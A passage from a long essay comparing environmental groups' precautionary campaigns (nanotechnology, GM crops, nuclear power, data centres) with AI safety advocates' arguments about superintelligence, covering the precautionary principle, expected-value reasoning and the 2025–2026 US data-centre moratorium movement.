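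Arnall distinguished "strong" AI, which would match human abilities in general, from "weak" AI, which does particular jobs such as spotting credit card fraud. Arnall concluded that strong AI would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone then reading, because it needed a long series of conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. A 1999 petition had called for an international commission to monitor and control AI, in case machines more capable than the human brain turned against people. This was close to what many AI safety advocates want today, but Arnall thought the fear behind it "not to be well founded", arguing that designers could build in failsafes, humans would keep the final decision, and intelligence need not bring aggression. Arnall thought people were more likely to become gradually dependent on machines, as in Kaczynski's passage.

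Arnall saw surveillance and war as the nearer dangers. The US Department of Defense was developing software to search government and commercial records for signs of terrorism, and aircraft that might one day kill without a human decision. In a foreword, Greenpeace's chief scientist, Doug Parr, agreed that spying was far more likely than a robot takeover. He complained that much of the work was happening in agencies, particularly the military, that "do not readily respond to public concern".

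Arnall's concern about surveillance and autonomous weapons has held up well. Arnall also wrote that no industry had found a strong motive for developing strong AI, and that scientists and business people were unlikely to grow closer on the subject, but that forecast has not held up. Parr mentioned in passing that people generally cannot follow the reasoning of artificial neural networks. Today's leading AI systems are built on such networks, and this difficulty is now one of the main reasons for fearing them.

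Parr wrote that "grey goo", or runaway self-copying machines, was "way off" but green goo might be closer, and that anything able to copy itself would need immense care. Arnall cited a company that hoped to build assemblers and wrote that even a slight risk of destroying the world was best avoided. Arnall nevertheless called a moratorium on nanotechnology impractical and probably damaging.

Greenpeace did not entirely follow its consultant. Greenpeace UK asked for a moratorium on releasing nanoparticles into the environment until there was clear evidence that they were safe, and mentioned self-replicating machines only as a longer-term problem. Parr pointed out that the US government was spending $710 million on nanotechnology, but only about $500,000 of it on studying environmental effects. He argued that new materials should be treated as hazardous until shown otherwise. Neither Parr nor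 Arnall proposed a similar rule for AI.

Parr was most interested in who controls the research. He thought people had accepted mobile phones and rejected GM crops because of each technology's "social constitution", meaning who is in charge, who benefits, who bears the risk, and whether the people who benefit are the ones who bear it. To him, nanotechnology looked more like GM crops. He proposed that a citizens' jury examine the research in each sector and recommend priorities, and that public science funders commit to considering its findings.

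The head of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, called Greenpeace's report "industrial terrorism" despite its mild conclusions (Kurzweil Library's *Greenpeace Wades Into Nano Debate With Report That Calls For Caution* (2003)). The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which had rejected the ETC Group's proposed moratorium, gave the report conditional support and called it "a step forward" (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Offers Qualified Endorsement of Greenpeace Nanotech Report* (2003)).

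### Bill McKibben says enough

Bill McKibben, an American environmentalist, wrote one of the first popular books on climate change in 1989 and later co-founded the climate campaign 350.org. His book *Enough* (2003) dealt mostly with altering the genes of future children, but also with robotics and nanotechnology. He mainly objected that such technologies, even if they worked perfectly, would take away the limits that give human lives their meaning. Slate's reviewer called the book "sophomoric" and unoriginal, according to The Kurzweil Library's *My Son, the Robot* (2003).

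Twenty years later, on the day the pause letter began to circulate, McKibben returned to the subject in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*. He supported slowing the work "by whatever peaceful means we can" and trying to shut the technology down before it did deep damage. He wrote that a tenth of the people building these systems thought the technology might wipe out humanity. That misreports the survey behind the figure, in which the median expert put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent.

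McKibben acknowledged that AI had worked out the structures of proteins much faster than laboratories could, which should speed up the search for drugs. But he thought avoiding extinction was the better bet, even if ordinary scientists needed a generation or two longer and some people died for lack of a drug. He also argued that fighting climate change did not require AI, because engineers had already made solar and wind power cheap. Most AI safety advocates would agree that avoiding extinction matters more than getting drugs sooner. Fewer would accept McKibben's claim that humans "don't require improvement", since many hope that safe AI will eventually cure diseases and extend lives.

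McKibben was writing in a personal newsletter. Low interviewed someone from 350.org for the study of environmental groups and AI, but none of the eight publications in that study came from the organisation.

### From goo to sunscreen

Grey goo drew some public attention in 2003. Michael Crichton had just published *Prey*, a thriller about swarming nanobots, and Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* linked the novel with Joy's essay and the ETC Group's call for a moratorium. But the group was already concentrating on other concerns. In early 2003 it published a paper on nanobiotechnology, which GMWatch, a website that campaigns against GM crops, shared with its readers. In April, ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) based the case for a moratorium on the lack of health, safety and environmental testing.

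In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended avoiding the release of manufactured nanoparticles as far as possible until more was known about them. The two academies found no evidence that self-replicating machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. That year Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that molecular factories would not need self-replicating robots.

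In a 2006 report on sunscreens and cosmetics, Friends of the Earth asked companies to withdraw products containing nanoparticles until they had proved them safe. In 2007 a coalition of environmental, consumer and labour organisations, including the ETC Group, published principles calling for nano-specific regulation, worker protection, labelling and manufacturers' liability. They won part of this in the EU, where cosmetics have had to carry the word "nano" beside any nanomaterial ingredient since July 2013.

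### Grading the internet

Greenpeace meanwhile began to campaign on computing, focusing on the electricity it used. From 2010 it pressed Facebook to stop relying on coal, and in December 2011 the company agreed to favour clean energy when choosing sites for data centres. Greenpeace also published a series of reports comparing internet companies' power supplies. The best known, *Clicking Clean* (2017), which Low describes as naming and shaming, gave Apple, Google and Facebook an A and Netflix a D. Low includes it among Greenpeace's publications on AI, alongside a 2024 report on threats to the climate, which is part of its current AI campaign.

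Grades suited a campaign aimed at internet companies. These companies can buy wind power without changing their products, customers understand a D, and a company that gets one wants to do as well as its rivals. But an AI safety advocate would have ranked the companies differently. Google, which scored near the top for electricity, also owned DeepMind, then one of the leading laboratories trying to build AI with general abilities.

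### Why the speculative risk faded

Environmental groups may have judged the danger correctly. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, and the writer most responsible for the fear of them backed away from it within two years of the ETC Group's report. Nanoparticles, however, were already on sale and workers were handling them, so a small organisation had good reason to focus on them. On AI, Greenpeace asked outside scientists for an assessment and accepted their conclusions, which were less frightening than the headlines. Its critics often accuse it of failing to do this.

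But grey goo also lacked people with a reason to campaign against it. Taipei Times (2003), reprinting a New York Times story, described *The Big Down* as an attempt to alarm a worldwide network of social, labour and environmental groups. Those groups had members who worked in factories, farmed or bought sunscreen, and grey goo threatened none of them more than anyone else. The ETC Group admitted that few organisations were watching nanotechnology. Its report described five, including itself and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped found to prepare society for nanotechnology and which supported its development.

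Like molecular assemblers, solar geoengineering has no particular victims yet, but campaigners have held a coalition together against it for years. They had balloon flights with dates and launch sites to oppose, while opponents of assemblers had no announced launch to stop.

The ETC Group's record supports the kinder explanation on grey goo. The group had called for a moratorium on nanoparticles before it published *The Big Down*, so grey goo was an extra argument that it could drop with little harm to the campaign. With AI, the lack of a constituency probably mattered more. Arnall's forecast was reasonable given the state of research in 2003, but the field changed quickly after neural networks began to improve around 2012. In those years, Greenpeace's supporters had much more reason to ask about coal than to ask for a new forecast. McKibben did not need a new forecast in 2023, because the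 argument of *Enough* had never depended on when the machines would be built.

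## Do Greens and AI safety advocates mean the same thing by precaution?

In 2003 Greenpeace's chief scientist wanted regulators to treat new nanomaterials as hazardous until somebody showed otherwise. The Future of Life Institute now wants governments to do much the same with superintelligence. Both are appeals to precaution, yet many people who accept one reject the other. This is partly because the precautionary principle has several versions, some far stricter than others. Most AI safety advocates also learned to think about risk in a different tradition, which weights the size of a loss by its probability.

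### From German policy to Rio

*Vorsorge* is German for care taken in advance. O'Riordan and Cameron (1994), in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, trace the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or precautionary principle, to German ideas of the 1930s about good household management, in which citizens, business and the state would steer change together. The federal government adopted the principle in its 1976 environmental report, according to Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt.

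The agency distinguishes precaution from the older duty to prevent danger, which requires officials to stop damage they can foresee with reasonable probability. Precaution applies earlier, when nobody is sure how bad the harm would be, how likely it is or what would cause it. The principle also covers using water, soil and air sparingly for the sake of later generations, so a German Green can object to an untested chemical and to a data centre's water use on the same grounds.

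O'Riordan and Cameron list six ideas that had become part of the precautionary principle by the early 1980s. They include acting before there is proof, leaving nature a margin for human error, putting the onus on whoever proposes a change, and proportionality, which means that restraint should not be unduly costly. Later versions of the principle kept only some of these ideas.

Governments adopted a mild version of the precautionary principle at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". A government can still decide that a measure costs too much. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), considers this version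 a truism that no reasonable person could object to, though a useful one when companies demand unambiguous evidence of harm before anyone regulates them.

### Who has to prove what

In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. The *Wingspread Statement*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if it is not serious or irreversible, and sets no limit on cost. It puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of the public. It also requires an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be affected and examines every alternative, including not going ahead. The Wingspread version therefore includes localism, while Principle 15 leaves the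 decision to states.

How demanding it is to put the burden of proof on a technology's proponents depends on how much they have to prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a misconception that they must prove safety with absolute certainty, since the idea is that they should meet some agreed standard. The burden also affects who does the research. A company has a reason to study its product if it must show the product is safe, but may prefer not to know if it can keep selling until someone proves harm.

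Some environmentalists asked for something close to certainty. Sunstein quotes Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth in the United States, who told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that activities with uncertain but significant risks should be prevented "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". The hearing was about human cloning and genetic modification. Blackwelder offered this as a general principle, while the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement sets a similar condition only for superintelligence.

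### Jonas and the priority of fear

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave precaution a moral basis in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and found many readers in the environmental movement. Technology, he observed, gives people a power to affect the distant future that far exceeds their ability to predict those effects. The people who will live with the results cannot be consulted. Jonas therefore argued that when forecasts conflict, decision-makers should give more weight to the gloomy one. He called this a "heuristic of fear" because imagining a loss shows people what they value.

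Another of Jonas's reasons for this bias was that evolution works in small steps and can survive its mistakes, while modern technology takes large steps that are hard to undo. He also thought that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. In his view, a leader may risk everything to save a nation from ruin, but not to improve an already tolerable life.

Critics object that people who systematically discount good news will end up with false beliefs. Defenders usually answer that regulators and scientists have different jobs. Scientists try not to assert a link that doesn't exist, while regulators worry more about missing a real one. Most people have a similar preference about virus scanners, and would rather have one that sometimes flags a harmless program than one that lets a dangerous program through.

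Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity is hard to apply to a field of maize, but it fits superintelligence almost exactly. An environmentalist who took it seriously would have reason to make AI one of their main concerns. Many AI safety advocates would like Jonas's other views less, since he was wary of extending the human life span and redesigning human nature, and they hope safe AI will help with both.

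### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he reads as requiring regulators to step in against any possible threat to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, rather than that it makes people too careful. Every option creates some risk of the same kind.

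Precautions can create risks of their own. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. Banning GM crops may deprive poor countries of cheaper or more nutritious food. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, as Germany later did. Even strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can backfire if the cost forces local water systems to close and people dig private wells with more arsenic in them.

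Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle tells them what to do because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing something more than missing a gain of the same size, they assume that nature is benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They may also picture a disaster so vividly that they ignore how unlikely it is, or overlook the side effects of preventing it.

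Greens can reply that the Wingspread version calls for comparing all the alternatives, so a reactor should be compared with wind turbines as well as with coal. Sunstein accepts in a footnote that cutting both coal and nuclear power may be sensible, but says that renewables have problems of feasibility and expense. That objection was stronger in 2003, before wind and solar power became cheap.

The objection also applies to a pause in AI development, which could delay new medicines or give a less careful developer time to catch up. Researchers at AI companies who oppose a pause often argue this way, and an AI safety advocate who relied only on the strong version would have no answer to them.

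### Gardiner's conditions

One solution is to specify when worst-case reasoning applies. Its simplest form is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. On its own, this rule is too cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

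In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner borrowed some restrictions from John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who had used a similar rule in a theory of justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, maximin is reasonable only if:

1. people have no reliable way to estimate how likely the outcomes are;
2. they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
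3. the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes they consider are realistic.

These conditions answer Sunstein's objection because they keep the rule from applying in some of the cases where he finds it contradictory. If banning a technology could be disastrous, the ban doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, so maximin doesn't apply. A Green who fears both climate change and meltdowns can use Gardiner's argument against reactors only by showing that a country can cut its emissions without nuclear power.

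Superintelligence meets the condition on probability better than reactors do, since reactors have decades of operating records and nobody has built a superintelligence. AI safety advocates have more trouble with the condition on gains. Someone who expects safe AI to cure most diseases cares a great deal about the gains, and so may not be justified in using the rule. McKibben can use it because he was willing to forgo such gains.

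Other philosophers doubt that any such rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, uses the varied habits of caution among navigators to argue that no single formula covers them. Earlier proofs showed that certain precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other criteria for making decisions. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends these proofs to cases where probabilities are unknown or outcomes cannot be compared.

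### Bostrom's arithmetic

AI safety advocates more often reason about expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this method in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) to argue that preventing human extinction matters more than almost anything else. At the time, Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where much of the early work on AI risk took place.

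The argument concerns existential risks, which threaten to end intelligent life that began on Earth or to ruin its long-term potential permanently. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it allows 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of about a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then be worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, or a hundred million. Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people simulated on computers across the reachable universe, far exceed the number of people alive today.

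The calculation treats a possible future life as worth as much as an existing one. Bostrom presents this as a simplifying assumption and says several other moral views also support preventing extinction. But the huge numbers depend on this assumption, and a campaigner defending a particular village would have little reason to accept it.

Bostrom's rule of thumb for this priority, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He distinguishes it from maximin, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. Extinction is possible whatever people do, if only through some cosmic accident, so every option has the same worst case. Following maximin would therefore mean choosing whatever is most enjoyable on the assumption that extinction is near.

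Some of Bostrom's reasoning sounds precautionary. He writes that an empty cave is unsafe if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. He also warns against trusting very low estimates of risk, because an analysis that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion probably has a much higher chance of containing a serious mistake. Most of the real danger may come from the possibility of such a mistake. Greens have long made a similar argument about the nuclear industry's accident figures.

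A deeper disagreement concerns what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never develops its technology as far as it could. One of his examples is a stable world government that blocks further technological change. Many Greens would consider it a success if humanity lived modestly within its ecological limits for a million years, but Bostrom would call that an existential catastrophe, even if everyone were content. He redefines sustainability as a safe path to advanced technology rather than a state in which humanity could remain. A follower of Bostrom can therefore support a long pause on superintelligence but has strong reasons to oppose a permanent ban.

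People in this tradition disagree about Bostrom's conclusion but usually accept his method. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), for example, rejects maxipok on the grounds that many other projects rival existential risk reduction in expected value.

### A worked example

A hypothetical technology yields a benefit of 100 unless disaster strikes. Refusing it brings no benefit or loss. The table shows what happens as the size and probability of the disaster change.

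| Chance of disaster | Loss | Expected value of going ahead | Expected-value rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 99 − 10 = 89 | Go | Stop |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 99 − 10,000 = −9,901 | Stop | Stop |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | about 100 − 10 = 90 | Go | Stop |

The 99 is the benefit of 100 multiplied by the 99 per cent chance of receiving it. The worst-case rule does not use the first column, so its answer is always to stop. Under the expected-value rule, the answer is to stop once the chance of disaster exceeds 100 / (100 + loss), which is about 9 per cent for a loss of 1,000 and about one in 10,000 for a loss of 1,000,000.

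People who reason about expected value therefore act more like those who follow the worst-case rule as the possible loss grows. With a loss as large as Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives, the smallest credible chance of disaster would outweigh almost any ordinary benefit. Most AI safety advocates don't need to rely on such small chances. Bostrom reports that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he admits that such figures are largely subjective. At a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the gamble fails the expected-value rule even with a loss of 1,000, because 90 minus 100 is negative.

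Uncertainty about the probability also favours caution. Suppose the loss is 1,000,000 and two equally trusted experts disagree about its probability, one putting it at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000. Averaging the results in the last two rows of the table gives about −4,900, so stopping is better under the expected-value rule. The lower estimate hardly affects the result. If its other conditions hold, Gardiner's version of the worst-case rule could also favour stopping, because nobody knows the probability.

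*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends an intermediate position, which gives worst cases extra weight without considering them alone. Someone who treated the disaster as ten times as likely as it is would value the gamble in the first row at 90 minus 100, and refuse it. Many people who buy insurance seem to think like this. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average.

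### Reactors yes, superintelligence no

Someone who applies the same expected-value reasoning to each technology can support nuclear power and GM crops and still want to stop superintelligence. To that person, a reactor resembles the first row of the table, with a serious but limited loss, a low probability and a real benefit. GM crops belong in the same row, with an even lower probability of loss, because of the evidence that GM food is as safe to eat as other food. Superintelligence belongs in the second row, because the loss would include everyone alive and possibly everyone who might have lived later.

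Greens may still find this inconsistent. AI safety advocates often leave out the arithmetic in public and say that nobody should build a system until its makers have shown that it is safe. Activists made the same demand about reactors and Monsanto's soybeans, and many of the people now making it about AI thought those activists were hysterical. Greens can fairly ask why unproven safety should be enough to stop an AI laboratory when it wasn't enough to stop a seed company.

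An AI safety advocate can argue that the standard of proof should rise with the size of the possible loss. This is the proportionality that O'Riordan and Cameron found in the German principle, and it is compatible with Principle 15. The Wingspread statement instead puts the burden of proof on the proponent of any activity that threatens harm, so an advocate who applies its language to AI has to say where it stops applying, and why. The advocate also needs to give numerical estimates of the risks, because without them the distinction between a reactor and a superintelligence rests only on what each person fears.

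Greens have reasons to distrust those numbers. The probability usually comes from experts whom the industry employs or trains, so Greens' distrust of corporations extends to it. Adding up gains and losses also hides who receives them. A reactor may be worth 89 to a country as a whole while the people living next to it bear most of the 10, and the Wingspread process was meant to give those people a say. Some Greens also don't accept that a reactor accident or an escaped gene belongs in the first row, because some of the damage can't be undone.

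But consistency is a problem for environmental groups too. Anyone who applies the Wingspread standard to a field of maize should also apply it to superintelligence. In 2003 Greenpeace asked for a moratorium on nanoparticles but not on AI. At the time it could have replied that the threat from AI was too remote to meet Gardiner's fourth condition, that a threat be realistic. A group that still gives that answer needs to explain why the many AI researchers who now take the threat seriously are wrong.

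### An environmental argument for regulating AI

Some lawyers worried about extinction have taken the principle directly from environmental law. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI that might wipe out humanity. They start from the Rio wording and reason that, because the possible damage is serious and irreversible, experts' disagreement about whether advanced AI threatens humanity can't justify delay. They then use the right to life in human rights law to turn this permission to act into an obligation. Druzin, the lead author, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

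They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who told the climate negotiations in 1991 that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They think the case for acting before there is proof is even stronger for AI, because humanity may have "only one shot" at keeping control of it. They see more room for error with climate change and biodiversity loss, though many conservationists would object that extinction is also irreversible.

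The legal argument is weakest outside environmental matters. Druzin and colleagues cite courts and scholars who have extended the principle to public health, but acknowledge that some experts confine it to environmental harm. In 2006 the World Trade Organization panel on Europe's GM moratorium noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The Law of the Sea tribunal came closer in 2024, when it told states in an opinion on greenhouse gases and the oceans that they must apply the precautionary approach where the science is uncertain. That opinion, requested by small island states, concerned pollution rather than computing.

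## What have environmental NGOs said and done about AI since 2024?

Environmental groups have mostly applied the precautionary principle to data centres, whereas Druzin and colleagues applied it to AI models. In 2024 and early 2025 the groups published reports on AI's electricity use and the companies behind it, but few had a settled policy. A campaign against new data centres then grew quickly in the United States. By September 2026 Food & Water Watch, the organisation leading the campaign, was also asking Congress to ban superintelligence.

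### What the early reports had in common

The best evidence on the early period is Sean Low's study of what positions environmental organisations were taking on AI and whether they had the people, money and allies to promote them. Low held nine interviews of about an hour each with staff of groups such as Greenpeace International, 350.org, WWF's Swedish branch and the World Resources Institute. Low also read eight publications, sorted the arguments by theme and mapped which organisations had worked together. The publications run from Greenpeace's *Clicking Clean* (2017) to *Within Bounds*, a statement with 15 demands that more than 130 organisations signed for the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

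Low found enough agreement in this material to describe a shared playbook, although almost none of the interviewees could confirm that their own organisation had a public position. Every interviewee described an internal policy on using AI that was either new or still in draft, so many groups were deciding whether their staff could use chatbots before deciding what to ask of governments.

Corporate power comes up in nearly all the material. One interviewee pointed out that the handful of American companies that dominate cloud computing also sell the leading AI tools. Interviewees thought these firms were using their influence to weaken regulation. One complained that the British government dropped the word "safety" from an official body's name after the American vice-president, JD Vance, came to the Paris summit. The AI Safety Institute did become the AI Security Institute that month, and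 many AI safety advocates also disliked the change.

The groups also link AI to fossil fuels. Technology companies sell AI to oil and gas firms, which use it to extract more fuel, and data centres need so much electricity that technology companies are moving into power generation. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and their co-authors added in their 2024 report that AI makes climate denial much cheaper to produce, while social media companies were cutting the teams that deal with false claims.

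The groups use the idea of justice to connect these complaints. They argue that the poor communities living with the pollution are often also the ones that companies and governments watch and manipulate through data. The Engine Room, a small digital rights organisation, used the word "extractivism" in 2022 for both mining and the collection of people's data. Using one word for both lets climate and privacy campaigners oppose the same companies while each keeps to their own issue.

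The NGOs want companies to disclose how much energy, water and minerals AI uses. They also want companies to add enough new renewable power in each data centre's region to cover every hour it runs, because a company that only matches its annual total can still use gas power on a windless night. Beyond Fossil Fuels wants hospitals, schools and households to have priority over AI that does not directly cut emissions. These demands would not prohibit companies from training a superintelligence.

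### Extinction and the missing theory

Low's themes do not include extinction. The closest mention comes from one interviewee, who described meetings with other campaign groups where people worried that AI would encode racial bias, cause inequality or possibly end in "the collapse of the world and democracy". The interviewee complained that these worries left little room to talk about the climate.

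The interviewees' expectations help to explain this. Most thought AI would go through the usual cycle of hype followed by a long settling down into useful and trivial products. "These things do shake out," one said, though not as fast as people would like. They disagreed about how much harm AI would do in the meantime. The more worried wanted strict regulation now because they expected companies to keep overbuilding, while others thought people who learned to use the tools could still shape them. Someone with either view would worry about power stations and monopolies but have little reason to prepare for AI that nobody can control.

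AI safety advocates expect AI to keep getting more capable, and so far they have been more accurate. Their factual disagreement with Greens may matter more than any difference in values. A Green who became convinced that superintelligence was a few years away could reach the advocates' conclusion using only the arguments Greens already make about irreversible harm.

One interviewee thought that environmental groups need "a theory of technology", a general way of deciding how to respond to disruptive technologies such as AI or quantum computing. This person argued that the best time to step in is before venture capital arrives, while researchers and small firms are still open to influence. Low takes up the suggestion, noting that the groups have tended to respond to new technologies late and inconsistently.

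The movement's history suggests that environmental groups already have part of such a theory. The ETC Group did step in early on nanotechnology. In 2003 Greenpeace's chief scientist, Doug Parr, asked who is in charge of a technology, who benefits and who bears the risk, and the groups in Low's study ask the same things about AI. But these questions are about control and fairness, and a campaigner could not use them to predict what a technology will be able to do in ten years. Greenpeace did ask that about AI in 2003 and got a wrong answer, so an early start would not have helped unless someone had kept checking the forecast.

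Two habits that interviewees described could also make NGOs change their positions suddenly. One interviewee said that groups campaign mainly through social media, where it is very hard to publish anything more nuanced than "Stop this from happening now!" Another was writing an AI strategy, and a colleague insisted on a section about what other NGOs were doing, as happened with every strategy. Groups that copy one another may say nothing for a long time and then all take a position at once.

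Low's sample has limits. Low found interviewees partly through recommendations from other interviewees, and most of the organisations are European. Many interviewees were technology staff rather than campaigners, and some introduced themselves as "just the tech person". Technology staff may like AI more than their colleagues do. Low submitted the article in July 2025, five months before the first big letter against data centres.

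### Groups that want to use AI well

Some environmental organisations see AI partly as a tool. Friends of the Earth England, Wales and Northern Ireland worked with We Are Open, a small consulting cooperative, on a 2025 report that gives campaigners seven principles for using AI. The report covers AI's environmental damage, from mining to disposal. But according to Low, it is more optimistic than most about experimenting with AI, because it argues that people who understand the tools and own some of them depend less on the big companies.

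WWF's Swedish branch goes further in a primer for food retailers that it wrote with AI Sweden. The primer is mainly about opportunities, and it often proposes using AI to limit the damage AI does. It favours voluntary frameworks that would make AI "net-positive", meaning that AI saves more than it uses. The branch is one of very few groups in the study with a government partner, the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova.

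A few interviewees were impatient with colleagues who treat any use of AI as a betrayal. "You can use AI and it doesn't make you an evil person," one said. Another interviewee thought AI was already doing so much harm that looking for sustainable uses was a little misleading. Some conservation work depends on AI. One interviewee who looked for the AI expert at a large NGO found someone using machine learning to study whales in satellite images.

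Campaigners who expect the big companies to abuse AI may want to stop them building it, or may want public and community alternatives, much as the Chesapeake Climate Action Network wants publicly funded geoengineering research. One interviewee worried that an American technology company might cut off an environmental group if the Trump administration labelled the group criminal. That risk is a reason not to depend on those companies, whether the group builds an alternative or does without.

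The two camps disagree less in practice than their positions suggest. A ban on new hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon build, would not stop a Swedish supermarket from using AI to predict its milk sales. The camps would clash over a request for more computing capacity on climate grounds.

### Two letters to Congress

Food & Water Watch, best known for opposing fracking and defending public water supplies, was the first national American organisation to call for a total moratorium on new AI data centres, according to Truthout's *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill to Pause New AI Data Centers Nationwide*. In December 2025 it sent Congress a letter making that demand, supported by more than 230 organisations. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a news report on Senator Bernie Sanders's website, lists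 rising electricity bills and the climate crisis as the letter's main concerns. Sanders was the first lawmaker to back the call, and later wrote that people had seen the idea as "radical, fringe and Luddite". By the time of that report, at least 11 states were considering similar policies.

On 11 June 2026 more than 520 organisations sent a second letter, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), though its text gives 48 states. The signatories included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Americans for Financial Reform, which works on banking. They called the expansion of data centres "one of the biggest environmental and social threats of our generation". Most of their reasons concerned energy, pollution, water and prices. They also said that data centres compound the effects of AI itself, namely lost jobs, social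 instability and economic concentration. The passage that Food & Water Watch quoted does not mention loss of control over AI.

The same day, several of the groups launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) lists its coordinating committee, which includes two groups with ties to earlier warnings about dangerous technology. Bill McKibben, who in 2023 wanted to stop AI for fear of extinction, founded Third Act, which organises older Americans. Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose Pennsylvania branch also has a seat, began in 1961 as a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. Both groups joined the coalition over energy, health and democracy.

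Matt Shorraw of the Pennsylvania physicians' group asked for "a precautionary approach", meaning a pause long enough to assess the risks and set safeguards. Third Act also wants time "to get it right". But Emily Wurth, Food & Water Watch's organising director, wants people to consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly, and the coalition's slogan is "No New Data Centers!" Some of these groups will probably keep opposing a data-centre company even if it cleans up its power supply, much as opposition to GM crops continued in Europe.

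The coalition's successes have been mostly local. By June 2026, members in Indiana had helped stop at least a dozen proposals, and the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network and its partners had won at least 17 local moratoria. Maine's legislature was the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on 4 June, which still needed the governor's signature. Industry allies suggested the Chinese Communist Party was behind the opposition. Food & Water Watch called this laughable and said people did not need anyone to explain their higher electricity bills to them.

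### Data centres on the ballot

Voters gave the campaign its best evidence of support on 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, most of which would restrict data centre construction in some way. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). The Dutch news site Drimble's *Kiezers* (2026) reported that both Democratic and Republican voters rejected the centres. Such measures tend to reach the ballot in places where people are already angry, so the results can't show how the whole country would vote.

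National polls show the same pattern, though less dramatically. In March 2026, Gallup asked Americans about an AI data centre in their area and about a nuclear plant. Fortune (2026) reports the data centre results, and Gallup (2026) reports the nuclear results.

| In their own area | Favour | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centre | 27% | 71% | 48% |
| Nuclear plant | 45% | 53% | 34% |

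Opposition to a local nuclear plant reached 63 per cent in 2001 and 2005, the highest in Gallup's series, so data centres are less welcome now than reactors were then. The comparison isn't exact, because Gallup's question described the plant as one of the ways to provide electricity for the country, which reminds people of a benefit. A data centre uses electricity, and residents may see little in return apart from tax revenue and a few jobs.

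Environmental concern explains only part of the opposition to data centres. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), 78 per cent of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed data centres, as did 52 per cent of those who did not. The gap was smaller for worry about the cost and supply of energy, with 73 per cent of those who worried opposed and 65 per cent of those who did not. The campaign that environmental groups lead therefore has many supporters who would not call themselves environmentalists.

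Attitudes to nuclear reactors still divide by gender and party. Gallup (2026) found that 67 per cent of women and 38 per cent of men opposed a nuclear plant in their area, as did 57 per cent of Democrats and 43 per cent of Republicans.

None of this measures fear of AI, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may still not want a data center near their home.

### Zeewolde

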